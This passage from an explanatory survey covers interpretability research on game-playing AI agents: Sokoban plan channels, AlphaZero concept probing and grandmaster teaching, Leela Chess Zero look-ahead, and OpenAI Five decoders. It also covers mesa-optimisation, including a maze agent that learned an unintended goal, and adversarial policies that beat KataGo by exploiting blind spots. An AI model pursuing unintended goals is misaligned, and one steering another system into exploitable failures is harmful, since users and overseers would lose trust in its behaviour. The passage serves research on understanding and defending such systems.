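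### How the network builds a plan

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) replaced the probes with the simpler method of inspecting all 96 channels in the network's hidden state, 32 in each layer. They found that many channels hold parts of the plan directly. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation at B2 means that the agent plans to push a box right from B2.

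| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Where boxes will go, one direction per channel | 20 |
| Where the agent will go, one direction per channel | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. To test whether these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased the values stored in them, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of medium levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

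Editing the channels also gave better control than editing through a probe. By the generous count, channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Since they now knew what the channels meant, they could read the weights between them. Leaving out many details, the rule for planning pushes to the right along a row is

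r(x) ← a·r(x) + f·r(x−1) + b·r(x+1) + s(x)

Here r(x) is the strength of the plan to push right from square x. The positive weights f and b extend a path forwards and backwards one square at a time. The last term, s(x), comes from the picture and is positive near boxes and targets but negative at walls. Other weights let a path turn, but they are weaker than the weights for going straight.

On our small board, ignoring branches that run into the outer wall, the calculation goes roughly like this:

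1. The box starts two possible paths from B2, one right and one down. The target starts a path backwards from C4, which puts "down" at B4.
2. The path going right extends from B2 to B3. The path from the target turns a corner and also puts "right" at B3, so the two join. Meanwhile, the path going down reaches C2 and turns right.
3. The wall at C3 gives pushing right a negative value there. The weights that extend paths now carry this value back along the path, weakening "right" at C2 and then "down" at B2.
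4. At B2, "right" is now stronger than "down" and suppresses it. The plan that remains is right, right, down.

The third step is a form of backtracking that needs no extra mechanism. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and the value at C3 is −2, the wall subtracts 1 from the square before it. A push there with a strength of 0.6 then falls to −0.4 and drops out of the plan.

To check these steps, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near one wall of a larger board positive, and the network planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated this test at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly collapsed. Making the values positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for channels that cover the distant future, but in only 48.9% for channels that cover roughly the next ten steps, where negative values also have other uses.

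If we remove the wall at C3, going down first becomes as good as going right first. On a level with two equal routes, both plans appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the weights between the two directions, both plans stayed active.

The rule doesn't measure path length, so it predicts that the network usually picks the shorter of two paths only because that one reaches the target first. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built plans for the same box, one along a 13-square route and the other along a 7-square route, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

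The agent learned on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its plan faded before reaching the target. If each square passed on 90% of the plan's strength, for instance, about 12% would be left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level it had failed before. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

### Does the agent really search?

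In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, meaning that it does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had looked for a number representing each plan's value and hadn't found one. They offered a reason in their 2025 paper. The strength of a path in the channels serves as its value, because obstacles lower it and the agent follows the strongest path. This value is unusual because it doesn't include the penalty for each step.

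The later paper goes further and calls the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the agent builds competing plans and chooses between them, but the evidence about its goal is weaker, because the experiments don't test whether it pursues the targets themselves or something that always accompanied them in training. Researchers did test this in the maze agent by moving the cheese, and they found a second goal that nobody had intended. However, nobody has traced how the maze agent plans its route, so we don't have a full account of both the goal and the planning for either agent.

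### How much of the Sokoban agent is explained?

This agent's mechanism is the best explained of any discussed so far. The researchers can also predict its moves far in advance, decode its plan and control it fairly well. But there is no single figure for how much of its behaviour they have explained. They have labelled 75 of the 96 channels, some only approximately. When they predicted each channel's activations from what it is supposed to represent, the average correlation was 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. The rule above is an average, and most of the individual sets of weights they show differ from it, often because they are shifted or cover an extra square or two.

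Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Lillicrap and Kording, and Hendrycks and Hiscott, expect a short explanation to miss exceptions like these.

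The Sokoban network is smaller than the maze network, but it plays a game that requires more planning, and researchers explained it in more detail. This is probably because the network applies the same weights at every square, so a few rules about neighbouring squares cover the whole board. What the network learned can be described briefly even though the number of possible levels is enormous. The comparison is evidence that harder tasks don't always lead to agents that are harder to understand. But six years passed between the discovery that extra time helps this agent and a detailed explanation of why, and the agent has only four possible moves.

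The network's design probably made the work easier too. Each part of the hidden state corresponds to a place on the board, so the researchers could see a plan as a line of active squares. Another type of network might store the same method in a form that is much harder to recognise, or might learn a different method. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they trained separately, but all four had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and other researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a chess network. None of these findings comes with an account as detailed as the one for Sokoban.

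Testing whether other agents plan in the same way requires checking each feature of the planning separately, since an agent could easily have some and not others. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists these features as separate claims, including that a probe confined to one small area can recover the plan, that the plan improves with each round of computation, and that it grows from both boxes and targets. Bush and colleagues still consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan at all.

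## What can be learned from chess and Go programs stronger than any human?

The Sokoban agent solves puzzles that people can solve, so researchers studying it knew roughly what a plan should look like. The best chess and Go programs play far better than any human, and they may have learned things that no person knows. They are therefore a good test of whether superhuman skill depends on concepts that people can understand.

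### Human concepts without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A hand-written procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses those outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, so over time the network gives high probability to good moves that once took a search to find.

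In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the chess network because it had never seen a human game. Image classifiers might contain human concepts only because people chose their labels, but AlphaZero was trained without human labels.

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. These include material (what each side's pieces are worth), mobility, king safety, threats and an overall score for the position. They added 116 more specific concepts, such as forks, pins and features of pawn structure. They then trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during training. A layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the probe's weights made it rely on only a few of them. For concepts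 with a numerical value c, they scored the probe's estimates ĉ on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Linear probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Over the first few layers, it became easier to decode whether a side could give check or capture the queen. Threats of checkmate by the opponent became easier to decode through all the layers, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead. Predictions of the general score for threats were most accurate in an early layer, and their accuracy then fell sharply. Later layers may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

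Many concepts began to appear after about 32,000 training steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described similar progress after looking at 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, while the one from step 32,000 had a solid grasp. He thought later versions improved mostly in how they judged attacks on the king. When McGrath and colleagues used a handful of Stockfish concepts to predict the network's estimate of the result, material started to matter around step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000.

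Some concepts could barely be decoded at any point, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, which puts a probe limited to a few activations at a disadvantage, so this result doesn't show that AlphaZero doesn't use pawn structure.

The probes' largest errors included 12 positions where the estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this capture because its search plays out exchanges before scoring the position. AlphaZero's network has no guarantee that exchanges have been played out, so its evaluation apparently includes the coming capture.

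This work reaches the grade of decoding, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation. They also explain why changing the board would be a hard way to test whether the network uses a concept. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, which changes other concepts as well.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences have no deep explanation. After the moves that begin the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four separately trained networks gave about 90% probability to a reply called the Berlin defence. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different reply. The two replies are about equally good according to opening theory, so which one a network prefers seems to depend on chance in training.

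*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* concludes that researchers should expect to find human concepts in a broader range of systems. But a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined, and the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's skill the human concepts account for.

### Looking for ideas that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without deciding in advance what they would be. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one strong enough to score about 68% against the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them:

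v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected continuations. If the chosen line scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 along some direction, and a rejected line scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, that direction satisfies the condition. It may represent something AlphaZero selects moves to increase. For something it selects moves to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Many directions would satisfy the condition by chance, so the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones and preferred directions that involve few activations.

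They then kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, they collected chess positions that fit it. They used an early version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that rarely picked the same moves as the finished program in those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

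Finally, Schut and colleagues filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and kept a concept if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

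"Novel" therefore has a narrow, statistical meaning here. A concept can pass the test even if chess players know every element of it, and Schut and colleagues say that many of AlphaZero's ideas combine known principles in unusual ways. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a black pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly weaker, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

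### What four grandmasters learned

To find out whether people could learn these concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's best players. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

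| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points reported beside it only fits 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12. Nearly half the gain also came from one player.

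Even a real gain doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the first puzzles may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced do so anyway. Unlike the test with student networks, the test with grandmasters had no comparison group that practised on other difficult positions. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

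One of the failures involved a concept about gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first round but not in one from the last. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more priority to material and king safety than AlphaZero does. They also point out that AlphaZero is not penalized for winning slowly and does not get tired.

The experiment is some evidence that people can learn from a superhuman program's internal concepts, at least when researchers choose the easiest ones to teach. It is much weaker evidence that people can explain those concepts. Schut and colleagues described a few but warned that the descriptions might miss much of the concepts' depth, and the grandmasters learned from examples. Olah expected something like this from networks above human level, whose concepts would be useful but take increasing effort to master.

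The method also gave the researchers some control over the network. For known strategic themes, such as vacating a square, they used labelled positions to find a direction in the network's activations that represented the theme. When they strengthened that direction, AlphaZero's network solved more puzzles on the theme, and the directions that best fitted their themes produced the largest improvements.

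### A chess network that looks ahead

A chess network could find strong moves by recognising familiar patterns or by working through what happens next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. They studied only the network that proposes moves, without the program's search. The network alone is very strong, with a rating over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, but the version that far surpasses people is the full program with search.

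The network has 109 million weights and is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and parts called attention heads pass information between squares. Like the Sokoban network's grid, this layout helped the researchers guess where to look for a future move.

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 to deliver checkmate. If the network calculates this sequence, it has to represent the rook's move somewhere before choosing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the information would be stored at the h4 square.

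They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice but hardly affected a weaker network, so that the change would matter mainly to a player that calculates future moves. Then they ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

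The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in the middle layers, and the square where the first move lands (g6) in the last layers. In layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

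The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They set this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, which would take a probability of 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

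Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether the network uses them to work out what a future move would achieve, Jenner and colleagues took the third move's square and stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of it. In the example, this would keep the network from detecting that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

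A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy from the trained network, but the same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained copy.

This evidence goes beyond decoding and explains part of the mechanism. Jenner and colleagues located some of the information and traced how some of it travels, but they don't know the full procedure. They chose positions where look-ahead was most likely, starting with 900,000 puzzles and keeping the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In 83% of those, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, as the Sokoban agent does.

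Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. But its look-ahead varied greatly with the position, so an explanation that works for one puzzle may not work for the next.

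The network doesn't always follow its look-ahead either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to what it calls forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move has only residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead failed or worked normally and was overridden. Its subtitle states the conclusion that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". If so, researchers could correctly identify a procedure inside a network and still predict the wrong move, unless they also knew when something else overrides that procedure.

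### Beating a superhuman Go program

The strongest evidence that a superhuman program can lack something obvious to people comes from an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it repeatedly play fixed versions of KataGo rather than copies of itself. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it couldn't read the weights. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

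The first adversary exploited the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on, under which an area containing enemy stones earns its owner nothing. A Go game ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones in areas that KataGo appeared to control, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary won on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so was safe, and repeated the attack. The new adversary found a more serious weakness. Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and leave it unprotected until it was too late to save.

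| Adversary | KataGo's defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing | None | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring-shaped groups | No early passing | No search | 100% |
| Ring-shaped groups | No early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring-shaped groups | None | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions per move made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games.

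The adversaries play Go so poorly that human amateurs can beat them. They beat KataGo only by steering it into positions it handles badly. The same strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it too, and used it to beat such programs consistently without help from a computer.

Defending against the attack was difficult. The rule against early passing stopped the first adversary but did not protect ring-shaped groups. According to Wang and colleagues, the core weakness also persisted in versions of KataGo trained against such attacks.

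KataGo's failure is easy to describe, and anyone who knows about it can predict when the program is likely to lose. For someone deciding whether to trust the program, this ability to predict may be more useful than a long list of decoded concepts. The failure also shows a risk in how researchers usually test probes. McGrath and colleagues tested theirs on positions from human games. A KataGo probe tested the same way might measure the safety of a group accurately in thousands of ordinary positions but fail in the strange ones that an adversary creates.

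### Learning from the moves or from the network

In his review of evhub's post on Olah's views, Daniel Filan wrote that strong Go programs had changed how people play, because players could copy the programs' opening sequences in the corners and check how each move in their own games affected the chance of winning. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs, although some researchers had tried to visualise their networks. He suggested starting with the endgame. Mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of it, so researchers could check whether a network had learned that theory, though to his knowledge nobody had found out.

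Filan wrote about a year after the 2019 post. The later attack on KataGo fits his observation, since people learned the winning strategy from the adversary's games. In chess, the grandmaster experiment is a partial exception. Schut and colleagues used the network's activations to find the concepts and choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters still studied a list of moves. The activations did help in choosing what to teach, at least for the student networks, which learned more from positions chosen this way than from random ones in AlphaZero's games.

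## What could be read from OpenAI Five?

The chess and Go networks receive the whole board and pick one move at a time. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, had to act several times a second for most of an hour, with much of the map hidden and no search procedure. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. Its developers could watch everything it did but often couldn't tell what it was trying to do, so they trained extra networks to read its hidden state.

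### Five copies of one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero with special abilities. Towers protect the routes to each base, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building inside the enemy's base. Players collect gold from computer-controlled units called creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

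*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Chess games usually last about 80 moves and Go games about 150. At each step the network received about 16,000 values and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250.

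The network had about 159 million weights, more than 100 times as many as the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. A single recurrent layer of 4,096 units contained 84% of them. Five copies of the network played together, one for each hero, with the same weights but separate hidden states. Their inputs were nearly identical because teammates share what they can see, but an extra input identified the hero each copy controlled.

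OpenAI simplified the task by giving the network facts such as each unit's position and health instead of pixels. It also limited the agent to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and used hand-written rules to decide which items to buy and which abilities to improve. Because the network received each tower's current health as an input, a decoder that recovered that number from the hidden state would prove very little. Recovering a forecast of when the tower will fall is more interesting.

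### Ten months of alterations

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The developers gave it 5 points for a victory, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and smaller amounts for gold and experience. It lost 1 point when a hero died. They also subtracted the other team's average reward, so anything that raised one team's reward lowered the other's.

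Training lasted ten months, and both the game and OpenAI's code kept changing. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the developers altered the partly trained network more than twenty times, which they called surgery. To give a layer that computes Wx some new inputs x′, for example, they added a column of zeros for each one:

[ W 0 ] · (x, x′) = Wx

The layer's output stays the same, so the agent loses no skill, and later training can adjust the zero weights if the new inputs are useful. The developers could not preserve the output exactly when they doubled the recurrent layer from 2,048 units to 4,096, because the new units fed back into the old ones. They instead gave the new weights small random values and accepted a slight change in the output. This increased the network from about 44 million weights to 157 million.

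Lillicrap and Kording observed that the code for training a network is short even when the resulting network is unreadable. OpenAI Five's full training history is much longer than such code, and some of it is still visible in the final network. The developers had no easy way to remove an input, so the network still received several obsolete ones, fixed at constant values. But that history wasn't necessary to reach the same level of skill. OpenAI later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the whole setup. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

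### Training a second network to read the first

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, three of the developers, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), asked whether the agent's hidden state contained information about what it would do in the next minute or two. They trained small multilayer networks, which they called hidden state decoders. Each uses the hidden state to predict one kind of event, such as the hero destroying a particular tower or reaching a particular part of the map.

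A decoder needs a correct answer to learn from at every step. Let xₜ be 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label for step t is then

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

The label is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by 899/900 for each step further back. At 7.5 steps a second, 60 seconds is 450 steps, so the label a minute before the event is (899/900)⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

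| Time until the event | Label |
|---|---|
| Next step | 1.00 |
| 30 seconds | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 0.47 |
| 2 minutes | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 0.08 |

These numbers mix how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. If a tower has an even chance of falling in exactly a minute and will otherwise survive, the best forecast is half of 0.61, or about 0.30. A tower that is certain to fall in nearly two and a half minutes has the same forecast. For this reason, Berner and colleagues warn that the forecasts for buildings aren't calibrated probabilities.

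For rewards, such as those for kills, Raiman and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum, yₜ = γ · yₜ₊₁ + xₜ. Two kills worth 1 point each, 30 and 60 seconds away, would give a label of 0.78 + 0.61 = 1.39. The rule for events would give 0.78, because it counts only the nearer kill.

Filling in the labels was harder than the rule suggests, because OpenAI's system cut games into segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds, and trained on each segment as it arrived, without waiting for the game to finish. If a tower is still standing at the end of a segment, nobody yet knows when it will fall. Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own forecast in place of the unknown outcome. If the decoder outputs 0.70 at the end of a segment, the label ten seconds earlier is 0.70 × γ⁷⁵, or about 0.64.

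The estimates spread backwards from each segment to the one before, as in temporal-difference learning, until the decoder can forecast events several segments away. An early mistake can spread backwards too. The decoder for the probability of winning worked the same way but without the discount. Its label in the last segment of a game was 1 or 0. In every earlier segment, the label was the decoder's own estimate at the end of that segment.

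Only the decoder for winning influenced the agent's weights. It altered them very slightly as it trained, for what Berner and colleagues call historical reasons, so training slightly favored making the chance of winning easy to read from the network. Another decoder predicted how each hero's wealth would rank within the team, and the hand-written shopping rules used its predictions to decide which heroes should buy items for everyone.

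### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 self-play games to choose the threshold above which a forecast counts as a "yes", then tested the decoders on 1,000 others. They measured recall, the share of destroyed buildings that a decoder forecast, and F1, which also penalises false alarms. If ten towers fall and a decoder forecasts eight of them but also gives four false alarms, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is about 0.73.

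Forecasts of which buildings the agent's own team would destroy reached their best after about 10,000 versions of the network (snapshots saved during training). Forecasts of which buildings the enemy would destroy kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. The decoders could also make correct forecasts earlier when they read the hidden states of longer-trained versions. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

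For example, at one point in the first game against OG, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, OpenAI Five was about to destroy them, and the decoders were also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy's base. It attacked the base towers 29 seconds later.

Attacks that the team abandoned are more informative. In the second game, the decoders forecast an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds, the team had approached it, and the decoders also forecast an attack on a second tower, on the left side of the enemy's base. An enemy hero came to defend the second tower 36 seconds later, and the decoders stopped forecasting that the attack would continue.

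Berner and colleagues describe a similar case from the first game. Two heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower, and the forecasts that they would help to destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased them away and the forecasts fell to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later, but zero was still correct because the decoders had to forecast whether each hero would take part. In other attacks, the forecasts correctly left out one or two heroes who were busy elsewhere.

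The decoders for kills and deaths helped explain shorter episodes. When a hero ran from its attackers, its predicted chance of dying rose sharply and then fell as the hero got away, which identified the move as an escape. When two heroes closed in on a single enemy, the predicted chance of a kill rose.

OpenAI Five's estimated probability of winning also followed the game closely. It dropped about five minutes into the first game, when OG killed three heroes in quick succession, and reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three of OG's. Berner and colleagues replayed the game through successive versions of Rerun and found that its estimates gradually approached OpenAI Five's, although the two agents had trained separately. This agreement suggests that the estimate depends mostly on the state of the game and not on the quirks of one network. It is weaker evidence of deep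 understanding because, as Berner and colleagues note, even fairly inexperienced spectators can tell who is ahead.

The developers used this decoder to choose heroes for OpenAI Five, which had never learned to choose its own. They based the choices on OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning, which they calculated for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups. When OG made its first choice, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The calculation also showed that OpenAI Five put a low value on a hero called Earthshaker, contrary to typical human opinion. The developers attribute this to the agent's trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities.

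Raiman and colleagues also looked at the weights directly. The network represents each action by a learned list of numbers, and they compared pairs of these lists by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They had a list of pairs that do similar things in the game. At the start of training these were no more alike than any others. They had become noticeably more similar after about 5,000 training steps and levelled off at around 30,000, while the average over all pairs stayed near 0.03. The network had therefore learned something about which actions resemble each other. But the researchers chose the pairs from what they already knew about the game, so the test couldn't reveal a similarity that people had missed.

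### Is it planning or forecasting?

Berner and colleagues ask whether a hero attacking a tower is carrying out a plan or just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The decoders were meant to help answer this, but the results fit both possibilities.

Raiman and colleagues argue that the hidden state is one of the few places where an agent could store what keeps its actions consistent over a long period. If a decoder can predict a future attack from the hidden state, they take that as evidence of a plan. This would be a good argument in the T-maze, where the cue disappears and nothing in the corridor replaces it. In Dota 2, however, most of the relevant information is still on the map. A tower stays damaged, and five heroes halfway along a road to it are still on that road a moment later. An agent that chose each action afresh from the current situation could keep attacking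 the same tower for a minute without storing an intention to do so.

The decoders' success at forecasting the enemy's attacks also complicates the planning interpretation. OpenAI Five doesn't control the enemy, so these forecasts can't be readings of its own plans. Neither can forecasts of a hero's death, which the agent is trying to avoid. If the hidden state contains enough information about the situation to forecast events the agent didn't plan, it may contain enough to forecast the agent's own attacks in the same way.

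Training also favored storing such information, whether or not the network plans. The agent's value estimate is a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state, and it is accurate only if it reflects future rewards. Those rewards include the team's points for towers minus the other team's. Training traced errors back through the agent's memory for only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so the value estimate had to account for everything later. Although the value estimate is a single number and the decoders pick out individual buildings and heroes, a network that tracks where everyone is and how strong they are to estimate its rewards has most of the information a decoder would need to predict which tower is in danger.

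There is better evidence that the agent's behaviour takes the distant future into account. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a time horizon of three minutes, roughly the period over which future rewards count, and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate improved up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. OpenAI Five itself finished with a horizon of 14 minutes. The agent evidently learned actions that bring rewards much later, but an agent can learn such actions as habits, just as a chess beginner can learn to develop knights early without being able to say what the knights will do.

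Researchers could test whether the hidden state gives better forecasts than the 16,000 input values by training the same decoders on each. If the inputs alone worked as well, the forecasts would be no evidence of a stored plan. Bush and colleagues ran the equivalent test for Sokoban, but neither paper on OpenAI Five reports one. The comparison between versions is only a partial substitute, because Raiman and colleagues don't say whether every version faced the same 1,000 games. If each version played its own, the later versions' games may have been easier to forecast because better players behave more consistently.

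A more demanding test would use two moments that look almost the same on the map but come before attacks on different towers. If the decoders could tell them apart, the difference would have to come from the agent's memory. Experimenters could swap the hidden states and see whether the attacks swapped too. They could also swap only one hero's hidden state. If that hero then left the group, it would have been following something in its own memory. If it stayed, the five copies may coordinate simply because they apply the same weights to nearly the same inputs.

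Neither paper reports an intervention on the hidden state, and the decoders' design would have made some interventions difficult. Bush and colleagues could add a probe's weights to the Sokoban agent's memory, but a decoder with several layers has no single direction to add. Experimenters could search for a small change to the hidden state that makes the decoder predict a different tower, but because of a quirk in the decoder, that change might alter the prediction without affecting the agent's behaviour.

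"Planning" is therefore a stronger term than the experiments support. They show that OpenAI Five's hidden state contains enough information to forecast many of its attacks about a minute ahead, which reaches the grades of prediction and decoding. Nobody has traced the mechanism that selects a tower, or used the hidden state to make the agent attack a different one. The decoders are also trained networks, so a person who watches their output knows which tower the team will probably attack, but not what in the hidden state led to the forecast.

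The forecasts could still be useful to people who don't need to know the mechanism. In a game OpenAI staged at the same event, people played alongside copies of the agent, which communicated parts of their plans to their human teammates. Raiman and colleagues suggest developing the decoders into a shared interface for such teams. A human teammate mainly needs the forecast to be right, and whether it reflects a plan or just the situation matters less.

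### Events that the decoders didn't cover

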